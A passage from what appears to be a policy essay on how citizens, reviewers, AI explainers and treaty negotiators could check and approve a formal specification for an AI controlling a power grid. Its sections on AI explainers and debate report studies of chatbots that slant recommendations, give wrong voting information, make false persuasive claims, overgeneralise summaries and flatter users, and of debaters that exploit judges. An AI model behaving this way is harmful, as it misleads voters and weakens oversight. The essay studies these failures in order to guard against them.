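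**Rival civil-society groups** are better placed to raise it. An association of home dialysis patients will look for brief interruptions to its members' supply, and a tenants' union will look for blocks with shared meters. Voters often know what these groups want, so they can more easily judge whose interests match their own. But few such groups employ anyone who can read a formal specification, and some have reasons to exaggerate. Agreement between groups that usually oppose each other, such as large industrial users and environmental campaigners, would be especially informative if each had paid for its own review.

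### Citizens' panels and the evidence from Oregon

Another option is to select a small group of citizens at random and give them time to question the experts. Oregon has done this for some ballot measures since 2010 through its Citizens' Initiative Review. A panel of roughly 20 to 24 voters, balanced to resemble the state's electorate, spends several days on one measure, questioning independent experts and campaigners from both sides. The panel then writes a one-page statement of the main facts and the best arguments for and against, which the state prints in the official voters' pamphlet.

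In survey experiments by the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues, voters randomly assigned to read the panel's statement answered factual questions about the measure more accurately than voters who had not read it. Kristinn Már and Gastil (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, found improvements in knowledge even among voters whose political loyalties gave them a reason to resist the facts.

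The effect on a real election is smaller, because many voters never see the statement. Surveys found that only about half of Oregon's voters knew of the review in 2012. In 2010 a panel opposed longer minimum sentences for certain crimes by 21 votes to 3, but the measure passed. Oregon's measures were written in English, so panellists could compare what experts told them with the text. A grid panel couldn't do that with the formula. It would depend on reviewers to find the loopholes, though it could press them on points they had avoided and judge whether the harms were acceptable.

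Panels can have more power than Oregon gives them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale for decisions about AI. At the lower end, a panel only informs the authority in charge. Further up, its proposal takes effect unless that authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and above that its decision is binding. The paper warns against giving a panel more power when its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or when outsiders can manipulate it, because this could lock in a bad decision.

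### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes binding panels even when they work well, because people who live under rules that others chose for them, even good rules, don't govern themselves. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can see the laws they obey as ones they could endorse on reflection. Asking them to accept whatever experts or a random panel decides demands blind deference, because they have no control over the reasoning.

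Lafont disputes the usual defence of random panels, that they resemble the public, because members change their minds as they learn and may end up thinking differently from the people outside. A voter also can't tell whether they would have joined the panel's majority. If a panel of 24 votes 15 to 9 for the grid specification, nine members rejected it after hearing the same evidence. Even with perfectly random selection, a panel that small has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so most of the public might have voted no after the same deliberation.

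In defense of panels, Hélène Landemore points out in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections also exclude most people from decision-making, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat. Mark Warren and John Gastil have argued that citizens can't study every question and have to choose where to place their trust. A panel of ordinary people with no agenda to promote may deserve that trust more than a party or a lobby group. Their argument is strong for a specification because almost nobody could study one alone.

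Lafont accepts panels as advisers and sees good uses for those that challenge a majority or alert the public to a neglected issue. Voters also defer less blindly when a panel publishes the cases that persuaded it, because they can look at a case such as the weekly cuts to 90,000 households and disagree. The grid's organisers should therefore let a panel write to voters but not decide for them.

### Rules for hiring and checking reviewers

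The operator should fund the reviews through a levy, but parliament or the regulator should set and pay the reviewers' fees. Each reviewer should receive the same fee whatever the verdict, and should disclose any income from the operator, its competitors or campaign groups. Part of the levy should pay for the critics' engineers.

The operator should not choose any of the reviewers. The regulator could appoint one and opponents of the AI another, with a third drawn by lot from a list of qualified teams. At least two should use different software and have no recent employer in common. To give them a track record, the organiser could ask each to examine practice specifications with 50 planted flaws and publish the results. This would also test their independence. If two reviewers work independently and each miss 10 of 50 equally difficult flaws, about two of their misses should be the same.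 If they share nine, the second reviewer adds very little.

Reviewers need at least as much access and computing power as the critics who search for bad cases. Everything that determines which controllers pass should be public, with narrow exceptions for details such as the location of a vulnerable substation. Every reviewer should be able to see the withheld details under a duty of confidentiality, and should tell voters if the secrecy prevented a proper check.

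Each team should finish its report before seeing the others, so that an early verdict doesn't influence the rest. The organiser should then publish all the reports in full and give the teams time to answer one another in writing. A joint statement that "experts found no major problems" could hide the objection of the one reviewer who noticed the offline meters. Panels should also publish their vote and the minority's reasons. A reviewer who says the text forbids something it permits should have to correct the statement publicly, and should lose part of the fee if the falsehood was deliberate.

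Finally, the organiser should offer a public reward for serious flaws, open to anyone, including the operator's staff. The reward can't replace reviewers' fees, because if a review costs €200,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the reward would have to be €2 million for the reviewer to break even on average. A fixed fee for the main reviewers and a smaller reward for everyone else would cost less and attract more kinds of reader. The amount should depend on how many people the flaw could harm, or the organiser will receive hundreds of reports about minor problems such as rounding. An unclaimed reward may only mean that nobody looked, so if nobody claims it, voters should learn how many teams tried and for how long.

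## Using AI systems to explain the specification

A reviewer who discovers the problem with offline meters can publish a report but can't discuss it with ten million households. An AI explainer could, by describing the specification to anyone who asked, answering follow-up questions and applying the rules to that person's circumstances. Many voters will use one whatever the organiser decides. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 messages that people had sent to AI systems about politics, and 64.7 per cent of them asked for information or an explanation.

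### The case for AI explainers

A voter who runs a dialysis machine at home might want to know whether the AI may cut their power for five hours every Tuesday. The leaflet may not cover this, and an engineer may never reply. An AI explainer can answer at any hour, in the voter's language, for a few cents, and rephrase its answer more simply. It could also send the case to the software that tests whether the specification allows it, and show the result beside its answer. The voter would then depend on the AI mainly to describe the case correctly to the software.

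People do learn from such conversations. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimate that up to 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice before the 2024 general election. They also asked 1,147 people to research topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups improved almost equally at telling true statements from false ones, and chatbot users finished 6 to 10 per cent sooner. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety.

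The British trials used models from 2024 and topics that thousands of web pages explain, whereas few pages will explain what "doing nothing" means in the grid specification. There is much less evidence on formal rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes two small groups, including lawyers and ethicists, who had to repair conflicting rules in a formal language. They fixed every conflict within 25 minutes with a language model's help, but only half the errors without it. Each group did the task both ways, so practice may account for some of the gain.

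AI advice may be most useful to people who would never read a leaflet. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash survey answers on taxes, immigration and climate from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, and asked it to recommend a party for each person. For a slim majority, it chose a party closer to their views on those issues than the one they had voted for. The improvement was larger among people with little formal education or interest in politics. In just over 10 per cent of cases, the advice risked a worse match.

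### The case against them

Atkinson and Saproza also found that Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula based on experts' ratings of the parties. It hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. A user would see only one recommendation, which might look reasonable. The researchers detected the slant only by comparing thousands of answers, and they could not trace its cause.

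A mistake shared by millions of people can shift a vote far more than many separate mistakes in random directions, which mostly cancel out. Suppose three million people consult the same explainer, and a wrong answer about short power cuts moves 4 per cent of them from no to yes. That adds 120,000 yes votes and removes as many no votes. Suppose instead that they consult 1,000 local advisers with 3,000 listeners each. If every adviser makes a mistake that moves 4 per cent of their listeners, but the direction varies randomly from adviser to adviser, the typical net movement is only about 3,800 voters.

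Before the American midterms of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives NPR's figures from a study of seven chatbots. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT's one time in ten, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Accuracy also depends on the format. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review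 of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48 per cent.

A voter can look up a registration deadline on an official website, but checking an AI system's explanation of the grid formula would require expertise that voters who need the explanation don't have.

### Persuasion and accuracy

An explainer could also set out to win votes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, making them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade.

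The extra claims were often wrong. This instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent. But a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Newer models are better at persuading people than expert humans are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. In one experiment, the AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The AI's effect shrank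 from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a voter might talk to an AI explainer the night before polling day, when the effect would have little time to fade.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per reply at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An organiser could put the same limits on an official explainer, although people who talked to the slower AI felt they had learned less.

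An official explainer would have instructions to inform, which may make its influence more benign. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models. Most discussed one of 12 policy topics, and a control group discussed travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue. This is encouraging, but all six models moved people in much the same way, so a voter who consults three rival explainers may be pushed in the same direction by all of them.

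Warnings can help protect people against AI persuasion, but they can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning before the conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the AI tried to correct a misconception, and telling people that the model was politically biased made the correction less effective. A warning on the grid explainer could likewise make voters ignore a true account of the weekly cuts to 90,000 households.

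### Summaries that claim too much

AI summaries of research tend to drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about the people studied into a claim about people in general, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them broaden conclusions more often.

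The same changes would seriously distort a report on the grid. "In tests on ten models, the controller added less than 0.001 to the yearly risk of a large blackout" could become "The AI keeps the risk of a blackout below 0.001". The new sentence omits the tests on ten models. It also applies the figure for added risk to the total risk, which is about twenty times as large.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models available up to March 2025, and Claude models did much better than the worst of the others. In *SciZoom* (2026), models summarised scientific papers at several levels of detail, and a model's summaries of the same paper contradicted one another in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. But summaries that agree with one another can all be too broad. An organiser should therefore check that the words "in every model", "added" and "more than six hours" are still there, and that each sentence agrees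 with the text.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue opposite sides of a question before a less informed judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find the answer alone. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

For a specification, one AI might argue that the limit protects people under every model of the grid. Its opponent could reply that the formula uses an average, and describe an AI that adds 0.008 in one model but still passes. The voter would then only have to consider that case rather than search the whole text.

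*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment with human judges, gives debate some support. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent.

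This success was modest. The people who read debates started ten points lower than those with a single adviser, so they finished only nine points ahead, and they were still wrong more than four times in ten. Combining the votes of several people who had read the same debate worked better, giving the right answer 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when confident people's votes counted for more. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A citizens' panel on the grid could therefore read a debate and vote before discussing it, so that the organiser has results from before and after the discussion.

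Replacing the human judges with AI is harder to justify. In the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall. Most of the other models showed no clear change unless the researchers had first given them true or false beliefs.

Carro and colleagues also review earlier work in which debate was better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A vote on a formal specification is close to the case where debate helped, since the AI systems can read the formula and most voters can't.

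Debate can still fail in several ways:

- Two copies of one model may both overlook the averaging, in which case neither will mention it.
- A debater may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of being right, which researchers call judge hacking.
- Some disputes, such as whether the world models are complete, still have no short test.
- The judge may be too far behind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four became less reliable as the system under scrutiny grew stronger.

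*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less combative method, in which the AI systems work together to break their disagreement into simpler points that the judge can verify. This method suits specifications well. If two explainers disagree about what the text permits, the organiser should require them to produce a case on which their readings differ, then run the software on that case to settle the disagreement.

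### Four ways an explainer can fail

An AI system that explains the specification can give wrong answers for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Using a more capable model may fix ordinary errors but not a slant introduced by the provider.

| Failure | What the organiser would see | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Answers change when the question is repeated, and mistakes favour both sides | Ask the same question twenty times in different words |
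| Slant built in by the provider | Mistakes persist and favour one side, whoever is asking | Plant equal numbers of flaws that help and harm the operator |
| Slant caused by the user's questions | The facts change with the user's apparent opinion | Have a supporter and an opponent of the AI ask about the same clause |
| One model drafts, translates and explains | The model misses flaws in its own texts that it finds in other people's | Give each model its own drafts and its rivals' drafts, with the authors' names removed |

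A provider's slant may be unintentional. Gemini's preference for the AfD could have come from its training data, its instructions or a poor knowledge of the parties' positions. The organiser can measure the slant without knowing its cause. Suppose an explainer gets 20 answers wrong on a balanced set of flaws, and 18 of those mistakes make the specification look safer than it is. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, 18 or more of the 20 would favour the operator in about one in 5,000 such tests.

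When users cause the slant in an AI system's answers, it is often called sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A voter who asks "Isn't it reassuring that the limit covers every model?" invites agreement, while one who asks "How could this leave me without power?" invites a search for loopholes. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. When Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed, users' beliefs in true and false statements changed no differently than with the ordinary version. But those users were researching familiar issues, and voters have less knowledge to help them spot a wrong answer about an obscure formula.

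Mistakes are hardest to notice when the same model drafts, translates and explains the specification, because everything appears consistent. If a model misreads "every model" as an average, it may write the average into the formula, translate it back as "across all models" and reassure a voter that the two match. The proofs in *AuXSpec* could succeed on wrong statements in the same way, because they showed only that a specification agreed with a runnable version of it, which could contain the same mistake. For the grid, the explainer should come from a different provider than the drafting and translating tools, although models from different providers can share mistakes too.

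### The planted-flaw test

An organiser can use planted flaws to test explainers as well as reviewers, but an explainer passes only if ordinary people learn about the flaws from it. Before the campaign starts, an independent body should run the test in five steps.

1. **Write the samples.** The body writes 30 short specifications with matching leaflets, each in a sound version and a version with one flaw. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common mistakes in formal translation that it could copy, including confusing "every" with "some", leaving out a condition and reversing an "if" statement. A reversal could turn "the AI cuts off a hospital only after warning it" into "the AI cuts off every hospital it has warned". Reviewers should add flaws from real drafts.

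2. **Let ordinary people use the explainers.** Each participant gets a leaflet and one explainer, chosen at random, that can read the formal text. Nobody mentions a possible flaw. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a model for this step. Its participants spent at least three minutes with a chatbot before deciding on a political proposal, and could ask it to explain the proposal, list pros and cons or debate it. A comparison group should get only the leaflet.

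3. **Ask about concrete cases.** Participants then say whether the specification allows a case that the flaw affects. Asking whether they feel well informed is not enough. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting-advice chatbot, people who used chatbots every day were more than twice as likely to report learning more, which may only show that they liked chatbots.

4. **Count false alarms.** An explainer that finds fault with everything would reveal every planted flaw. *LeanSide* (2026), an AI system that checks students' ordinary-language proofs with the help of Lean, wrongly reported an error in 11 of 56 correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete. A grid explainer that did this would turn voters against sound specifications.

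5. **Publish and repeat.** The body publishes every provider's results, the flaws and the conversations, after removing personal details. It then writes new flaws for the next round, since providers could train their models on the old ones.

About 600 participants per explainer would give an overall score accurate to within roughly 8 percentage points. At €10 per participant, testing five explainers would cost €30,000. The body should use ordinary accounts, so that providers can't supply a special version for the test. It should test popular chatbots as well as candidates for the official role, because voters will use the chatbots anyway. If a provider updates its model during the campaign, the old score no longer applies.

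Every explainer should also be asked directly whether the leaflet and the formula match. An explainer that finds the flaw when an expert asks, but rarely mentions it to ordinary users, can help but needs better instructions. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a chatbot in the United States and India, concluded that users' engagement and sense of efficacy matter more for learning than explanations do. An explainer that reveals a mismatch only when asked will therefore help curious people most, so an official explainer should mention any mismatch at the start.

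The test covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, so a high score would not show that an explainer could notice other kinds, such as two undersea cables missing from the world models.

### Trying the test on the averaging flaw

Suppose the leaflet states that the AI must stay within 0.001 in every agreed model. The formula in the sound version of the specification sets this limit, but the one in the flawed version limits only the average across the models. For a flaw this important, the body might test 400 people per explainer, half with each version, and ask them all whether the specification lets an AI run if it adds 0.0002 in nine models and 0.008 in the tenth.

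The answer is yes in the flawed version, because the average is 0.00098, and no in the sound one. Here are some invented results:

| | Say yes, flawed version (correct) | Say yes, sound version (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet only | 16% | 15% | 1 point |
| Explainer A | 71% | 12% | 59 points |
| Explainer B | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Explainer C | 31% | 9% | 22 points |

People who read only the leaflet can't tell the versions apart, because their leaflets are identical. Explainer B seems best if the organiser looks only at results for the flawed version, but most of its users also say yes when the formula is sound. It has made them more suspicious without helping them much to distinguish a flawed formula from a sound one. Explainer A is clearly the best of the three, and the difference between B and C could be due to chance.

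The conversations would show what went wrong with C. If C mentioned the average in only a third of them, it probably failed to identify the flaw or its importance. If C mentioned the average in three-quarters, users probably missed it among the other facts. In that case, the provider could make C give shorter answers that begin with the case of the tenth model, then repeat the test with new participants.

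To check A for slant, the organiser would plant the opposite flaw. The leaflet would say that the limit applies to the average, while the formula would require every model to pass. This flaw would hurt the operator, because the formula would block an AI that the leaflet allows. If A scored about 59 points again, the organiser would have no evidence of slant on this clause. If A scored 85, it would be much better at revealing mistakes that hurt the operator than mistakes that put the public at risk, and the organiser should not make it the official explainer.

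## Holding the vote and settling which text binds

People who read an explainer that passes the planted-flaw test might learn that the grid formula limits only the average across the models. Their options depend on the kind of vote. A citizen in a referendum can vote no. A member of parliament can propose an amendment that restores "every model", and a state negotiating a treaty can refuse to sign until the others accept that change.

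### A referendum, a parliament or a treaty

| | Referendum | Parliament | Treaty among states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the approvers amend the text? | No, unless they can comment on a draft first | Yes, until the final vote | Yes, during negotiations |
| Can they delay? | Rarely, once officials have set the date | Yes, if a majority agrees | Yes, each state can ratify when it is ready |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, but only as a majority | Yes, but only as a majority | Yes, each state for itself |

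A referendum can give a specification the widest backing, but it is the worst time to discover a flaw. If a critic shows two weeks before polling day that the program records zero hours for offline meters, voters have to accept the flaw or reject the whole text. The law that calls the referendum should therefore let an independent body postpone it when reviewers confirm a serious flaw. A parliament could correct the definition, but the Dutch debate on flood limits suggests that legislators may not look for such flaws. For the grid, parliament should finish amending the text before any referendum.

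Suppose five neighbouring states share one grid and want a treaty on the AI that runs it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. All the states that draw up a treaty must normally agree on its text, though at an international conference two-thirds are enough unless they choose another rule. Each state then decides for itself whether to be bound. It can attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

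The negotiators should forbid reservations to the formula, because one controller can't easily follow five versions of it. If one state changed six hours to four, the controller would have to satisfy both definitions or the states would have to split the grid. The negotiators also need their own rule for correcting the formula, since an amendment to a treaty among several states normally binds only those that accept it. They should also include a right to withdraw. Without one, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

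### States without their own reviewers

Technical capacity is unequal in all three venues. The operator employs more engineers than a tenants' union, and a minister has more advisers than an opposition member. Within one country, parliament can reduce the gap by making the operator pay for independent reviews, but nobody can impose such a levy on five sovereign states.

Suppose only two of the five states employ people who can read the specification, and the other three ratify because those two did. The five ratifications are then no better evidence that the text is sound than the first two were. The two states' reviewers will also look mainly for harms to their own populations. If nearly every home in their countries has its own meter, they have little reason to question a definition that counts meters, even if half the people in a third state live in apartment blocks with shared meters.

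Treaty law can make this worse. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that doesn't object to another state's reservation within twelve months generally counts as having accepted it. A ministry without a logician could this way accept a looser definition of "household" that nobody there understood.

Opinions differ on how much it would cost to catch up. In *LSPR's Panel Discussion on 'Rules as Code'* (Governatori, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Guido Governatori called turning legislation into code extremely time-consuming and expensive. He estimated that one person can encode about 45 pages a day, with a high risk of burnout. Hamish Fraser, a software developer, thought that developing countries could do it, and that countries with less invested in existing systems might even overtake the others. AI has probably lowered the cost since then. An AI explainer from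 the country that drafted the text is convenient, but a state that checks the text only that way has not reviewed it independently.

Sharing reviewers would help more. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues suggest in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that advocacy groups or regulators with enough expertise could represent the public in decisions about AI. The five states could likewise fund a joint review office in proportion to their wealth, and give the three without reviewers a majority on its board. No state should have to ratify before the office has reported on the effects there.

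### Turning separate approvals into collective consent

A majority vote counts approvals but doesn't measure how badly the result would hurt the losing side. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which was funded by ARIA, studies how a group could derive collective consent from its members' attitudes. Each voter ranks the options and marks which are acceptable. The rules then block some options, and the rest receive collective consent. The rules may block every option or none, and if several remain, somebody has to choose between them later.

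Dong and colleagues identify three grounds for blocking an option and develop a rule for each:

- **Too little support.** Block any option that fewer than a fixed share of voters accept. The right share depends on the decision and could be 40 per cent in one case and 90 per cent in another.
- **Disproportionate harm to a minority.** Let a group block an option if all its members reject it and the share of options that they all prefer to it is greater than 1 − (size of the group ÷ number of voters). Roughly speaking, 30 per cent of voters can block the worst 30 per cent of options if they agree on which those are.
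- **A clearly better option.** If everyone accepts some option, block every option that anybody rejects. If no option is acceptable to everyone, compare them in pairs. A voter counts in favour of A over B if they accept A and reject B, or if they reject both but prefer A. An option survives if it wins or ties against every other, either directly or through a chain of such comparisons.

Suppose ten voters are choosing the limit on the yearly risk that the grid AI may add, and a stricter limit means smaller savings on their bills. Three depend on medical equipment at home, five mainly want lower bills, and two are in between.

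| Limit | Three with medical equipment | Five who want lower bills | Two in between | Total who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | First choice, all accept | Last choice, all reject | Last choice, both reject | 3 |
| 0.0005 | Second choice, all accept | Third choice, all accept | Second choice, both accept | 10 |
| 0.001 | Third choice, one accepts | Second choice, all accept | First choice, both accept | 8 |
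| 0.003 | Last choice, all reject | First choice, all accept | Third choice, both accept | 7 |

If an option needs the support of at least half the voters, 0.0001 fails. The limit of 0.003 has seven supporters, but the three voters with medical equipment can block it. A group of three can block an option if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to it. These three all reject 0.003 and prefer the other three limits, which make up 75 per cent of the options. The limit of 0.001 passes both of these rules but fails the last one, because two people reject it while everyone accepts 0.0005.

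So only 0.0005 receives collective consent, although seven of the ten voters prefer 0.001, which would win an ordinary vote between the two. The seven could complain that two people have overruled them, but they can accept 0.0005, while the two cannot accept 0.001. This difference is a good reason to side with the two if they could die in a blackout, but a much weaker one if they only dislike the price.

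Dong and colleagues tested the rules on data that included 60 cases built from a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. In 37 of the 60 cases, a simple majority threshold let through options that a minority should have been able to block. In all 60, the minority rule alone let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted. They therefore propose a combined rule in which a group's power depends on its size relative to the number of people who accept the option, not to the whole electorate. Against the limit of 0.003, the three voters would have a weight of 3 ÷ 7, or 43 per cent, instead of 30 per cent.

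The minority rule also depends on who writes the list of options. If the developer adds a limit of 0.01 that nobody wants, the three voters prefer only three of the five options, or 60 per cent, to 0.003. They can then no longer block 0.003, though they can block 0.01. The combined version would withstand one such addition but not two. An independent body should therefore draw up the list, and critics should be able to add to it. The list should always include keeping the present operators, since Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to develop and deploy an AI system at all as the first collective decision.

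Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully, but some would gain by lying. If three of the five who want lower bills pretended to reject 0.0005, it would lose to 0.001 by three votes to two and drop out.

The rules also take voters' attitudes as given, so they don't test whether anyone was informed. Suppose the three voters with medical equipment accept 0.0005 only because they think it covers every power cut. When they learn that it permits five-hour cuts every week, they reject all four limits. The rules still select 0.0005, now with seven acceptances instead of ten, because every option contains the definition the three object to. If the comprehension test reveals an objection like this, the list needs an option with a different definition.

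Few electorates would rank and mark every option on a long list, so the method is more practical for a citizens' panel, a parliamentary committee or the five states.

### Whether the formal text should prevail

The approvers should also decide in advance which version binds if the formula and the full translation disagree. One option is to let the formula prevail. The operator would then know exactly what it had to obey, and states could check certificates without arguing over words. But this would disadvantage people who relied on the translation. If the translation used the word "homes" while the formula counted meters, the count of meters would be binding.

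New Zealand researchers Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes considered a similar choice for ordinary laws in *Legislation as Code* (2021), and opposed enacting them in code. According to a summary by the study's funder, the New Zealand Law Foundation, they thought this would undermine the separation of powers and the role of judges, and give the executive too much power (*Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future*, 2021). Judges decide what the words of a law mean in cases that nobody foresaw. If the law were a program, its output would already settle those cases, and the people who wrote it would often work for a government agency.

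The researchers still favour public models of the law in code, provided that the written law prevails. Such models could improve government services and access to justice. If officials, companies and civil-society groups built them in the open, outsiders could find faults before a system went into use. The researchers also criticised a bill for a compulsory internet filter because it let agencies decide how the filter would work before anyone had published an appeals procedure. A grid law that set the limit at 0.001 but let the operator define "household" would have the same weakness.

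Some of the replies come from advocates of "rules as code", a movement that began in New Zealand in 2018 and wants governments to publish rules in a form that computers can use. Jason Morris answered an earlier test case from the same project in *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, arguing that a law has no meaning apart from someone's interpretation of it. Code and a lawyer's advice both contain an interpretation, but code is easier to test. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a computer can easily check them all, while no lawyer has time to. Lisa Burton Crawford, in an essay for Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (2025), adds that much legislation already consists of complicated "if, then" rules, so writing it for machines would change less than people assume.

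These are good arguments for writing the code, but they don't show that it should have the force of law. A court can reject a lawyer's interpretation, and it needs the same power over a programmer's. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) in Jersey's legislative drafting office reports that only a minority of advocates want code to be the official source of law, while most want it only to explain the enacted text. CRLP would write the code while the law is still a draft, so that drafters can correct any mistakes the code reveals. In a panel discussion with colleagues, Governatori expected natural language to remain the "ground truth".

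Officials can apply a tax law without any code, but no verifier can check a grid controller against a safety specification written in ordinary English. The formula therefore has to govern the system from minute to minute. The New Zealand argument is still a strong reason not to give the formula final authority in a dispute.

### Plain text first, or two equal texts

If the plain text prevails, people are bound by the version they could read, and judges can interpret it as they do other laws. The drafters also have a strong reason to get the translation right, because a mistake could make their certified controller unlawful. The main drawback is that a valid certificate would no longer show that the operator was obeying the law. Ordinary English can also leave questions open, such as whether rotating three-hour cuts can add up to a six-hour blackout.

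Treaties written in several languages are a precedent for treating the two texts as equal. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, each official language version has equal authority unless the treaty gives one priority. Interpreters presume that the versions mean the same thing. If a difference appears, they first try to resolve it using the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. If that fails, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, given that purpose. The article refers to "languages", and it is unclear whether a logical formula is one, so the negotiators should state in the treaty that the formula is an official version.

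Giving the two texts equal authority might still favour the formula. *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* (Hansen-Lohrey, 2025) describes a case in which an English text protected "interests" and the Italian version protected "diritti reali", a narrower term for rights in property. The International Court of Justice chose the sense of "interests" that matched the Italian. In a trade dispute over timber, the English word "goods" had a narrow and a broad sense, and the judges chose the broad one because it matched the French and Spanish. In both cases, the judges gave the ambiguous word the meaning it shared with the other versions. "Household" has several meanings in English but only one in the formula, a meter, so a judge looking for a shared meaning might well choose that one. Drafters can prevent this by defining a household in the plain-language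 text as a home. The two versions then have no meaning in common, and the judge has to turn to the treaty's purpose of protecting people from blackouts.

The outcome of such disputes is hard to predict. Hansen-Lohrey finds little guidance on when interpreters must compare the versions or how they should reconcile them, and Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, thinks that Article 33 provides only a "veneer of certainty". A grid AI would also keep making decisions while lawyers argued. The approvers could therefore add a rule suspending the disputed clause when two equally authoritative texts conflict, until an arbiter has ruled.

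"Suspend" needs a careful definition, because suspending the clause that limits blackouts would free the AI from that limit. Instead, the AI should run during the dispute only if it passes under both texts. This test can be severe, and it would stop both controllers compared earlier, since each passed under only one definition of a blackout. Opponents might also search for trivial differences between the texts to shut the AI down. To trigger a suspension, they should have to produce a case in which the two texts give different results and the difference affects whether the controller passes.

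For the grid, two equal texts with this rule are the best choice, as long as the present operators can take over, because neither the drafters nor the public then bears all the consequences of a mistake. If there is no safe fallback, the plain text should prevail on every point the approvers decided. In either case, "plain text" should mean the full translation, not the summary.

### When a mistranslation would undo a state's consent

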